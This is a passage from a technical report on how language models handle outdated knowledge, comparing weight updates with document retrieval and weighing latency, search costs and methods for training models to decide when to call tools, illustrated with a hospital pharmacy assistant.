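Suppose 2% of a domain's facts change each month and a developer retrains the model every six months. Just before retraining, the share of outdated answers is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11.4\%$$

The average over the six months is about 5.8%. This assumes that the model's facts were all correct on the day of retraining, all are equally likely to change, none changes back, and users ask about all of them equally often.

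The first assumption is generous, because training data usually ends some months before a model is released. With a three-month gap, 5.9% of the answers are outdated on release day, and 16.6% by the time the next version replaces the model.

It is even less realistic to assume that all facts change at the same rate. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* that a country's population figure may stay usable for a decade and a president's name for about four years, while an interest rate goes out of date sooner. Suppose instead that a tenth of the facts change at 20% a month and the rest never do. The average is still 2% a month, but after six months 74% of the changeable facts are outdated. If half of the pharmacists' questions concern those facts, 37% of the answers are wrong. A developer could move only that tenth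 into a well-kept database and leave the rest in the weights.

### Why confidence does not reveal age

Suppose the training data contains many consistent reports from the spring that amoxicillin is scarce. The model then gives "scarce" a high probability and repeats it in every sample. When supply recovers after the training cutoff, the weights don't change. The same question, with no date in the prompt, produces exactly the same probabilities in April and in December, so any confidence measure based on them is also the same in both months, even though the answer is out of date by December.

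*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 1,342 Wikidata facts about who governs a place, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. A fact counted as changed for a model if the correct answer at that model's cutoff differed from the correct answer in April 2026. For example, when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Wolf, the governor at its cutoff, instead of Shapiro.

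They then tried to pick out the changed facts with existing methods, including the probability of the answer, agreement between samples, and classifiers trained to detect truthfulness or uncertainty from the model's internal state. These methods had an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. In 31% of the cases where a model named someone who had already left the post before its training cutoff, it was more certain than in its median correct answer.

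A classifier trained specifically to recognise changed facts reached 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it had not seen. It can't have detected events that the model never read about. More likely, the internal state reflects how prone a fact is to change, such as how often a team replaces its coach. The researchers compared the classifier with a formula that uses only a fact's history:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau)}$$

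Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff $\tau$, and $t_q$ is the date the question asks about. The formula applies the earlier decay calculation to a single fact. On facts that had changed before, the formula reached 0.71 and the classifier 0.91, so the internal state contains information beyond the rate of change. The classifier did worse on facts that rarely appear with a date in a large public training corpus, which probably include facts about obscure drugs.

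In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of its answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, the formula 49%, and a measure of the model's uncertainty 45%. A hospital that uses a commercial model can't read the model's internal state, but it could apply the formula or require a lookup for every question about supply.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model can be less current than its developer's stated cutoff suggests. Recent events are thinly covered in training data, as the gap between Claude Haiku's two dates showed. *Dated Data* (2024) defines a model's effective cutoff as the date that its knowledge of a particular source matches, and finds that this often differs greatly from the reported date. The two main causes are that new web crawls contain a lot of old material and that deduplication software handles near-identical versions of a page badly. If twenty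 websites copied a drug shortage notice in March and only one reported its withdrawal in August, a model trained on all of them may still learn that the drug is scarce.

Models answer questions about medical advice less accurately when the advice changed recently. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger asked 12 models about recommendations that official bodies had reversed. All the models scored almost perfectly on reversals that were years old. On recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and Llama 3.1 8B 64%, although the recent questions may also have been harder.

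Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* to measure cutoffs directly. It contains 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could have predicted reliably. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which a model's average score dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
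|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |

Claude's early drop may reflect more declined questions rather than less knowledge. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, while the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47%. If a declined question scores zero, the answers it did give averaged 1.75 in both periods. GPT-OSS's results are more worrying because it still answered two thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, and by the same calculation those answers averaged only 0.28.

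Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff doesn't help much. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS gave September 2021, almost three years before its published cutoff. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Some questions also give no sign that the date matters. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The level was the limit the European Union had set in February 2024. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention the EU limit or that its knowledge might be out of date.

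### What year a model assumes

A model can allow for the age of its knowledge only if it has some idea of today's date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2022 there". Continuing with "was" implies that 2022 is past, while "is" or "will" implies that it is present or future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past.

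In 13 models without instruction training, the implied year was on average ten months from the training cutoff. In instruction-trained models, both measures fell within a year of the cutoff. By default, then, a model answers as if the date were still close to its training cutoff, which may be a year or more before the user's question.

A prompt that gave a different year changed the model's stated year in 94.6% of cases but its implied year in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on data with shifted years brought the implied year to the target in one of eight models. The study did not test whether this mismatch leads to outdated answers, and a model that uses the wrong tense may still look up facts when it should. But it shows that an assistant can report today's date correctly without treating its other knowledge as old.

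A date in the question can help if the model has stored answers for several dates. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how this works in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. In their example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with Real Madrid if the sentence begins "In 2010" and Juventus if it begins "In 2020". They recorded a model's internal state at the player's name in one sentence and copied it into the other. This made the team for the first sentence's year more likely and the team for the second sentence's year less likely, while the likelihood of teams from other years barely changed.

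The old and new answers therefore coexist in the weights, and the year helps the model select one. The researchers tested models with about 8 billion parameters and used only facts that the models already answered correctly for at least two different years. If a pharmacist asks about December 2026 and training ended in June, the model has no December list to select.

### Updating the weights

To update a model through continued pretraining, a hospital would go through roughly these steps.

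1. **Collect** the new documents and identify the older ones that they replace.
2. **Prepare** the training text by restating the new facts in varied forms and mixing in older text to limit forgetting.
3. **Train** the model.
4. **Test** it on the new facts, on old facts that still hold, and on old facts that it should no longer give.
5. **Redeploy** it, and retrain any classifier that reads its internal state.

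Studies since 2021, including one by Lazaridou and colleagues, have found that in many domains models do worse as the gap grows between the dates of their training text and the test text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied repeated updating on a much larger scale. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on a web crawl from May 2013, then updated them with each of the 113 later crawls up to July 2024.

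The best method replayed older crawls and started each successive update at a lower learning rate. On general web text, it nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation. Without replay, the models forgot much of the older web text. Giving every past month equal weight didn't work well either, because by the end less than 1% of each update's training text was new.

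Replay can also undermine an update when facts change quickly. It made the models worse at predicting Stack Overflow answers and the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, though it helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a more stable library. These tests measured text prediction, so they don't show how often an updated model gives the current answer. A hospital that replayed last spring's shortage lists would teach the model the old shortages again. To avoid this, it would have to know which documents are outdated and leave them out.

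In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B a series of 20 invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. They taught the facts one at a time, without training the model again on earlier ones. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning all 20. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the relevant fact in its prompt, though under more lenient grading.

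Whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later ones. After learning ten more facts, it correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact if the later ones were taught by repetition, regardless of how it had learned the original, and 44–48% if they were taught with varied examples. A hospital that taught a model one month's facts with varied examples could therefore still lose them by teaching the next month's by repetition.

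The models still retained part of what they had learned about the forgotten facts, however. In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact. Training had raised the log-probability of a statement of that fact, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. The experiment did not replace one value with another, but it suggests that a model could retain an old shortage in its weights after an update and report it when someone words the question differently. Testing an updated model with a single question per drug would not rule this out.

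Another approach, knowledge editing, changes selected weights to correct individual facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 500,000 questions drawn from five months of changes to Wikidata. Retrieval outperformed editing, and continual fine-tuning could too if the weights of successive models were merged. The number of changes shows how many corrections a general-purpose model might need, but it is a poor measure of how fast the world changes, because many were late additions about the past, such as who taught the medieval poet Omar Khayyám.

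### Updating a document store

Updating a document store takes fewer steps. Software fetches the new document, removes the old version or marks it as replaced, and adds the new text to the index. Someone should then check that a typical question finds the new version. The model does not change, so the update cannot make it forget other facts. If 2% of the facts change each month and the hospital refreshes the store daily, no more than about 0.1% of them are out of date at any time.

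That figure assumes the old version is gone, which public search engines don't guarantee. In 2023, Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, a test of current facts with 600 handwritten questions. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *HoH*, their study of outdated information, that it often led even leading commercial systems with search to give wrong answers.

Researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then built a store that contained both old and new versions of the articles. A right answer scored 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. Over 10,000 questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 51.7% of the maximum and Qwen2.5-7B 29.9%. Even when the search had found the current passage, an outdated one beside it lowered the scores by at least 20%. This happened even though the prompt included today's date, each document's date and an instruction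 to prefer the newest information.

The models tended to reply that they did not know when a search found nothing relevant, but they often gave a confident wrong answer when it found only an outdated passage. So leaving an expired shortage notice in the store can be worse than having no notice.

An outdated document can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers after some heart attacks. They took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added one genuine but outdated recommendation. With about 50 questions per model, Llama 3.1 8B then got 30% wrong and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% wrong. Telling the models to follow the document when it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Developers often write such instructions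 to keep a model from relying on its memory, but the instructions also make it more likely to repeat outdated information.

Outdated documents also misled more knowledgeable models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the documents were current, four open models followed them in 97–100% of trials, so the models can use evidence well but are bad at judging whether it still applies.

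### Why a date is not enough

Readers can't tell from a publication date when advice stopped being valid. A ten-year-old page on how warfarin works may still be correct, while a shortage notice from last month may be outdated. Ahmed and colleagues separated a document's date from its validity in a test with 50 reversals of advice. They showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the supposed date of the question, so that the advice was valid in one case and outdated in the other.

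With the dates alone, the models rarely changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had ceased to apply, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. Each entry in the shortage database should therefore have an end date or a note of what replaced it, as well as the date it was written.

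Software can also filter results before they reach the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking system that favours recent documents. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the documents' dates were accurate, but helped little when dates were missing. When dates were wrong, it could favour the outdated document. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) is stricter and drops every fact that a later one has replaced. This suits a shortage list, where each new entry for a drug replaces the last. It is harder to apply to treatment guidelines, because a new guideline may replace only part of an old one.

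The same work found that some tests of such systems mark old facts with labels such as "outdated" or "legacy", so a model can pick the right answer by reading the label. Removing such labels from an earlier benchmark lowered the accuracy of the comparison systems by up to 14 points. A hospital that tests its assistant should use old notices as staff filed them, without adding warnings.

Tools change, just as facts do. If the shortage database renames a field or is replaced by a new service, a model that learned the old format may write queries that fail. Huang and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to use several tools, one after another. The models learned each tool quickly but forgot much about the earlier ones unless training also replayed examples from them. Today's systems avoid part of this problem by putting tool descriptions in the prompt, where a developer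 can edit them.

### A security model built around lookups

Facts in computer security change daily, as researchers report new software vulnerabilities and attackers begin to exploit old ones. Santillana (2026) built *VectraYX-Nano*, a Spanish-language model with only 42 million parameters, to answer security analysts' questions using outside databases. He argues that such a model should learn to look facts up instead of memorising them when three conditions hold: the facts change faster than a developer can retrain the model, a small set of tools covers the questions, and wrong answers have serious consequences.

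His own results complicate the condition about speed. A full training run took about four hours on one graphics processor and cost about $4, so he could retrain the model every night. But he would first need many restatements of a new vulnerability for the model to learn it reliably, and each update could damage what it had already learned. Meeting the condition therefore depends on how long a model takes to learn facts reliably, which may be much longer than the training run itself.

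One test asked for summaries of 500 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026 that were not in the small model's pretraining data, and measured how many of the expected words appeared. The small model, with 42 million parameters, scored 33%, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples scored 34%, and GPT-4o scored 33%. A model could earn part of its score by repeating the vulnerability's identifier, which was in the question and counted as an expected word. The similar scores suggest that none of the models had much information about the vulnerabilities, and that making a model larger does not help with facts it has not seen.

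Having only a few tools helps less if the model picks the wrong one. On 200 questions that each required one of five tools, VectraYX-Nano named the right tool 23% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice if the questions were spread evenly. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 88%. Santillana checked only which tool the first call named and did not run the lookups, so neither score measures how often an analyst would get a correct answer.

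Even when an error would be serious, declining to answer can be better than calling a tool if the tool's result is unreliable, according to the earlier rule for when to call one. A result may be unreliable because the record is old, so the conditions for calling a tool should also require that someone keeps its source current. For example, some of VectraYX-Nano's tools read a local copy of public vulnerability data, which will go out of date if nobody refreshes it.

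The pharmacy's shortage list meets all these conditions as long as the hospital maintains it, but the mechanism of warfarin does not, because it hardly changes. The goji question falls in between, because the evidence changes slowly but a new case report could appear at any time. A wrong answer could harm the patient, so the assistant should search, give the date of whatever it finds, and say so if it finds nothing.

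## Latency and cost

Searching for goji case reports takes time and money every time a pharmacist asks about them. Training the reports into the model costs far more at the start but adds almost nothing to the cost of each question until the next update, so which method is cheaper depends on how many questions arrive between updates. Some products need answers faster than a search can return them, even when searching would be cheaper.

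### Where the time goes

With $n$ rounds of tool calls, the delay is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_{\text{request},i} + t_{\text{search},i} + t_{\text{read},i}\right) + t_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $t_{\text{request}}$ includes any reasoning before the model writes the request, and $t_{\text{search}}$ includes network time. Only the final term applies to an answer from memory.

In *LatentRAG*, Zheng and Worring (2026) timed these steps for Qwen2.5-7B on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, with a local index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The model took 200 milliseconds to answer from memory. The table compares a single retrieval with Search-R1, a version of the model trained to search repeatedly, up to four times in this test.

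| Step | One retrieval | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | 50 ms | 108 ms |
| Reasoning | none | 4,021 ms |
| Writing queries | none | 803 ms |
| Searching the index | 91 ms | 210 ms |
| Writing the answer | 218 ms | 231 ms |
| Total | 359 ms | 5,372 ms |
| Questions answered correctly | 25.7% | 42.5% |

In one test of Search-R1, searching took only 4% of the time, while reasoning and writing queries took 90%. Reading took less than 0.1 milliseconds per token and writing took about 30 milliseconds, because a model reads all its input at once but writes one token at a time.

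Answering from memory is therefore fast only if the model can recall the fact without much reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most with obscure facts, but 500 tokens of reasoning would take 15 seconds at this speed, much longer than a single retrieval. Better serving software makes answering faster with or without retrieval. With vLLM, a program for running models efficiently, Search-R1's average time per question fell to 1.5 seconds, though one question in twenty still took about 2.5 seconds or more.

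A language model that uses the live web can spend longer fetching pages than generating text. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured a median of about 6 seconds to fetch and process a page, and found that web access took up to 53.7% of an agent's running time. In the system described in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a Google search and the browsing that followed took 80 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for a model call.

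The model can also be slow when it runs on someone else's servers. Bian and colleagues sent the same question to several hosted models every hour for five days in July 2025. Llama 3.1 405B took from 6.5 seconds to 7.5 minutes to answer. Slow calls delay answers from memory too, but an agent that looks facts up makes more calls. If 5% of calls are slow, an agent that makes five calls has a 23% chance that at least one is slow.

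### How extra rounds add up

In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026), an agent that searches chat logs took 14.5 seconds and used 9,600 tokens per task when limited to one search. When it could search more, it averaged two searches, 31.3 seconds and 17,400 tokens. Research tasks need many more steps. Zheng and Worring's 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 22 steps and 166 seconds on one set of these tasks, and 29 steps and 468 seconds on another. The paper gives these times in milliseconds, but 29 steps of writing and searching cannot fit into half a second, so this report reads them as seconds.

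Tokens can grow faster than the number of rounds, because the model receives all the earlier results again at each step. If the conversation starts with $c$ tokens and each search adds $r$, the total input over $n$ searches and the final answer is

$$(n+1)\,c + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,r$$

With $c = 1{,}000$ and $r = 8{,}000$, one search takes 10,000 input tokens and ten searches take 451,000. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $4 per million input tokens, the ten-search task would cost $1.80, not counting output tokens or search fees.

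Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated processing. The provider keeps its processed copy of the earlier text and charges less to reuse it. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20 per million. The ten-search task contains 81,000 distinct tokens, so its input would cost about $0.48.

### What shortens the wait

If the assistant has to check three interactions and none depends on another, it can send all three requests at once. Three lookups of 6 seconds each then take about 6 seconds instead of 18, and the model goes through fewer rounds. This doesn't work when one result determines the next query, as when an agent learns the Latin name for goji from one report and then searches for that name.

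Software can sometimes guess the model's next step and start it early. Bian and colleagues had a smaller model predict which page the main model would open and fetch it while the main model was still reasoning. This made the time spent waiting for the web up to 3.2 times shorter. With that maximum reduction, a task that spends 53.7% of its time waiting for the web would take 37% less time overall. Wrong guesses don't change the answer, but they waste computation and page requests. A similar approach in *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) made whole tasks up to 1.65 times as fast.

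In LatentRAG, Zheng and Worring's own method, the model processes a short row of special tokens in one pass and sends the resulting internal states to the retriever, instead of writing out its reasoning and queries. This cut the average delay from 5,372 to 593 milliseconds with about the same accuracy. However, people can't read these queries, and turning them back into text raises the delay to about 2 seconds. A hospital that wants a record of what its assistant searched for would have to accept the longer delay.

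A developer can also save and reuse search results. *Cortex* (2025) proposes matching saved results by meaning, so a question about wolfberries could reuse an earlier search for goji. The matching has to be strict, because a question about goji and heparin, another blood thinner, needs a different answer. Saved results also go out of date, so a copy of the shortage list should expire as soon as the list changes.

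A smaller index mainly saves storage. Singh and colleagues got most of the benefit of retrieval by storing one token per model parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model, that is about 4 gigabytes of plain text, compared with 80 gigabytes for the largest store they tested. A smaller index would save little time in a system like Zheng and Worring's, where searching 21 million passages took under a tenth of a second. But large indexes need more hardware. When Zheng and Worring tested larger retrieval models, the index no longer fitted on one H100 GPU, so they used three.

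### What a search costs

OpenAI (*Flagship models*) and Anthropic (*Pricing*) both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the price of the tokens that a search returns. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month, and one request can trigger several paid searches.

Suppose a search returns 8,000 tokens. OpenAI bills for that many tokens per search on two of its older small models, and Anthropic estimates that three average web pages contain about as many. At list prices in late 2026, one such search costs as follows.

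| Model | Input price per million tokens | Returned text | Search fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.064 | $0.010 | $0.074 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.016 | $0.010 | $0.026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.006 | $0.014 | $0.020 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.010 | $0.011 |

The returned text costs more than the search fee on expensive models and less on cheap ones. With a fee of $10 per 1,000 searches and 8,000 returned tokens per search, the two costs are equal at an input price of $1.25 per million tokens. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) puts a complete searched answer at $0.03 to $0.10, which fits the upper rows of the table. The fee can be much lower with another supplier. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) assumes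 $0.50 per 1,000 searches.

The hospital's own shortage database charges no fee and returns a short answer. If the model writes a 50-token request and gets 200 tokens back, the lookup costs about $0.004 at Fable's prices and $0.001 at Sonnet's. These amounts are part of the cost $c$ in the earlier rule for when to call a tool.

Needless searches cost as much as useful ones. In Wu and colleagues' test, searching for all 500 entities raised GPT-5.5's score by only 0.01. At $10 per 1,000 searches, that would cost at least $5 in fees, plus the charge for the returned text.

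### When training pays for itself

Suppose that preparing the text, training the model and testing it cost $F$ for each update, and that each question answered without a tool saves $s$. Training pays once the number of questions between updates exceeds

$$N = \frac{F}{s}$$

With $F = \$50{,}000$ and $s = \$0.01$, that is 5 million questions. Both figures are illustrative, but current prices make the $50,000 plausible. At Sonnet's discounted rate for non-urgent work, generating as much text as EntiGraph's 455-million-token corpus would cost about $2,300 in output tokens. Training on that text for two passes would cost about $22,750 at OpenAI's listed price for GPT-4.1. Staff time and testing could easily account for the remaining $25,000 or so.

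Two things push the figure up. A trained model may still need the tool for a share $u$ of the questions, which therefore save nothing. It may also need its own servers, at an extra cost $H$ between updates:

$$N = \frac{F + H}{(1-u)\,s}$$

The table uses the same $F$ and $s$. The hosting cost assumes two graphics processors running all year at $3 an hour each, which is also an illustrative price.

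| Updates | Questions that still need the tool | Extra hosting per year | Break-even, questions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | None | None | 5 million |
| Yearly | Half | None | 10 million |
| Yearly | None | $52,560 | 10.3 million |
| Monthly | None | None | 60 million |
| Monthly | Half | None | 120 million |
| Monthly | Half | $52,560 | 131 million |

A hospital whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day, or 3.65 million a year, would save at most $36,500 a year, less than the cost of one update. A national service with a hundred times as many users could save enough to cover an update within days if its documents rarely changed.

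The break-even point depends heavily on what the tool costs. If every question would otherwise need a web search on Fable, $s$ is about $0.076 including the request, and training breaks even at about 660,000 questions. If training replaces lookups in the hospital's own database, $s$ is about $0.004 on the same model, and it breaks even at about 14 million. Training therefore saves the most when it replaces long search results, and very little when it replaces short database entries such as those on the shortage list.

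All of this assumes the trained model answers as well as the one with the tool. If it gives one more wrong answer per 1,000 questions, and each wrong answer costs $10 of a pharmacist's time, those errors cancel the saving of $0.01 per question. The comparison should also use the same base model on both sides. Moving from Fable to a small open model lowers the bill, but a small model with a search tool would also be cheap.

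### Running costs on each side

A customer of a shared commercial model pays only for the tokens it uses. A hospital with its own model pays for servers even overnight, when few pharmacists ask anything, and needs people to keep them running. When the hospital replaces the base model, it has to train and test again, though this should cost less than the first round because it can reuse the prepared text.

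Hosted custom models do not avoid this. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will remain available only until the company retires their base models. OpenAI still offers two models for fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but its price list marks both as deprecated. A hospital that trains an open-weight model can keep it for as long as it likes, but general models will keep improving.

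An index also costs money to maintain. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for stored files after the first gigabyte, so storing 50 gigabytes would cost about $1,800 a year. It also charges $2.50 per 1,000 file searches. The staff who remove outdated notices and check that tables are converted to text correctly probably cost more. The developer must also reprocess every document after switching to a different embedding model, the program that turns passages into searchable lists of numbers.

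Outside services can also change their prices. The token prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, although its search fee has no scheduled increase. Both models and search services can fail or be withdrawn. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 would have stopped an assistant built on either of them, wherever it got its facts. A hospital that runs both the model and the document store itself avoids most of this dependence but pays the server costs for both.

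### When delay decides

Autocomplete leaves the least time for retrieval. Someone typing 40 words a minute presses a key about every 0.3 seconds, so even the single local retrieval that took 359 milliseconds would often finish too late. The model has to rely on its weights or on text fetched before the person began typing.

A voice assistant has a little more time. It can make a quick lookup in a local database, and for a longer one it can say that it is checking. But 5 seconds of silence on the phone is awkward, and 80 seconds makes the assistant unusable. Faster models help somewhat. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a slow website to respond.

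An assistant on a phone or a ward tablet may have no network connection. That favours knowledge in the weights, but a small device can hold only a small model. In Ponkshe and colleagues' tests, a 400-million-parameter model with search answered more questions correctly on average than SmolLM3-3B without it, though its pretraining used about 6,700 times less computation. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 0.8 gigabytes and the larger one 6. The researchers' web index would not fit on a phone, but a hospital's guidelines might take only a few megabytes. A small model with a local copy of those guidelines could be the better choice offline, as long as the device updates the copy whenever it reconnects.

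Delay hardly matters for a research report. A pharmacist who asks for a review of everything published on warfarin and herbal products can do something else during the eight-minute wait, and reading the papers without help would take much longer. The hospital can pay less if it can wait hours for the review. OpenAI takes 30% off token prices for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off for those with an eight-hour window.

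## Teaching a model when to call a tool

When models choose whether to search, they often look up facts they can already give correctly and skip searches they need. A developer can avoid the problem by making the model search every time, but this adds the expense and delay just described. The alternative is to train the model to decide when to search, which is worthwhile only if the benefit of fewer searches outweighs any loss of correct answers.

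### Keeping only the calls that help

A model can learn to call tools by imitation, but it first needs good examples. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model write its own. They gave GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system.

1. **Propose.** Guided by a few handwritten examples, the model goes through ordinary web text and inserts calls where one might help.
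2. **Run.** Software runs each call and records the result.
3. **Filter.** The method keeps a call only if its result makes the text that follows easier to predict.
4. **Train.** The model continues training on the text with the surviving calls in place.

The filter keeps a call if

$$\min\left(L_{\text{no call}},\ L_{\text{call without result}}\right) - L_{\text{call with result}} \;\ge\; \tau$$

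Each $L$ is the model's loss on the next five tokens, with the nearest weighted most heavily, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. The first term takes the smaller of two losses because writing a question can lower the loss even without an answer. For example, a model may predict the name of Coca-Cola's manufacturer more easily after writing a question about who makes the drink.

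In a sentence about the length of the Nile, the result "6,853 km" lowered the loss by 2.08, so that call was worth keeping. In a medical text, a call that divided a count of 85 patients by 23, which was a percentage, raised the loss slightly. The filter is also imperfect. One search, prompted by the advertising line "Catch this fast train to success!", returned a passage about a 1971 single and still lowered the loss by 0.92.

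The filter roughly measures how useful a tool call is to this particular model. If the model already predicts a fact well, a call can't reduce the loss much. Useful calls can be rare, though. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator.

On T-REx, a set of short statements that are each missing a final fact, Toolformer completed 53.5% correctly, compared with 34.9% without tools. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 39.8%. But Toolformer called a tool for 98.1% of the statements, because the researchers had made calls easier to trigger by starting one whenever the marker that opens a call was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

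With the usual rule, which always takes the most likely token, the model called a tool for only 40.3% of the statements. It got 44.3% of the others right from memory, well above the 34.9% it averaged across all statements without tools. But its overall score was 47.8%, lower than in the other run. Comparing the two runs suggests that tools would have raised its accuracy by nearly 10 points on the statements it answered from memory. The model tended to call tools for statements it was more likely to get wrong without them, but it made too few calls.

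### Marking which steps need a tool

A question may need a tool for only one of its steps. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trained models on worked solutions that state at each step whether to use a tool, and why. In the paper's example, a question about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company takes two steps. The model can recall that Cook runs Apple, because the company's chief executive rarely changes, but it should search for the chip.

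GPT-4o wrote the solutions, guided by the answers in existing datasets. The questions covered mathematics, facts that change over time (adapted from FreshQA) and vague requests that require asking the user for details. The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Tool use fell by 24% on average. On the questions about changing facts, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, while its searches fell from 2.05 to 1.05 per question. On MINTQA, a set of questions about new and obscure facts that was not part of the training, its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%, and its tool calls fell from 4.03 to 1.06 per question.

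All five trained models made between 1.00 and 1.05 searches per question about changing facts. Qian and colleagues consider this nearly ideal, since each question needs at least one search. But a model that had learned to search once for every question would produce the same numbers. The training set may have encouraged this, because the researchers had removed every question that needed no tool.

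School mathematics problems are a better test of whether a model avoids unnecessary tool calls, because models can solve many of them unaided. Of the problems Llama 3.1 8B could solve unaided, it called a tool on 66% before training and 38% after. On harder competition problems, the rate hardly changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. Every model also learned from the same labels, even though a 70-billion-parameter model knows facts that a 7-billion-parameter one does not.

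### Learning to search by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let a model try to answer questions using a search engine and rewarded it for right answers.

1. The model receives a question and an instruction that it may search if it lacks some knowledge.
2. It reasons in writing. When it writes a query between two special markers, software runs the search on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages.
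3. The model continues, searching again if it chooses, until it answers or reaches a limit. The complete attempt is called a rollout.
4. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the model's choices in successful rollouts more likely and those in unsuccessful ones less likely.

One version of the last step, called GRPO, compares several rollouts for the same question. Rollout $i$ gets the score

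$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. A positive score makes the rollout's tokens more likely. If every rollout is right, or every one is wrong, the scores are all zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The update excludes the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. Search-Native Pretraining similarly leaves search results out of its loss. When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved passages in the update, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

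With the mask, the model did far better than either an untrained model given passages from a single search (30.4%) or a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine (27.6%). It had learned to search well, but it also searched more and more as training went on.

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested a published Search-R1 model and found that it searched for every question, including the 27.6% it could answer correctly from memory.

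### Why rewarding only the answer leads to overuse

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time from memory and 91% with a tool. If it calls the tool on a share $x$ of its attempts, its average reward is

$$0.90(1-x) + 0.91x = 0.90 + 0.01x$$

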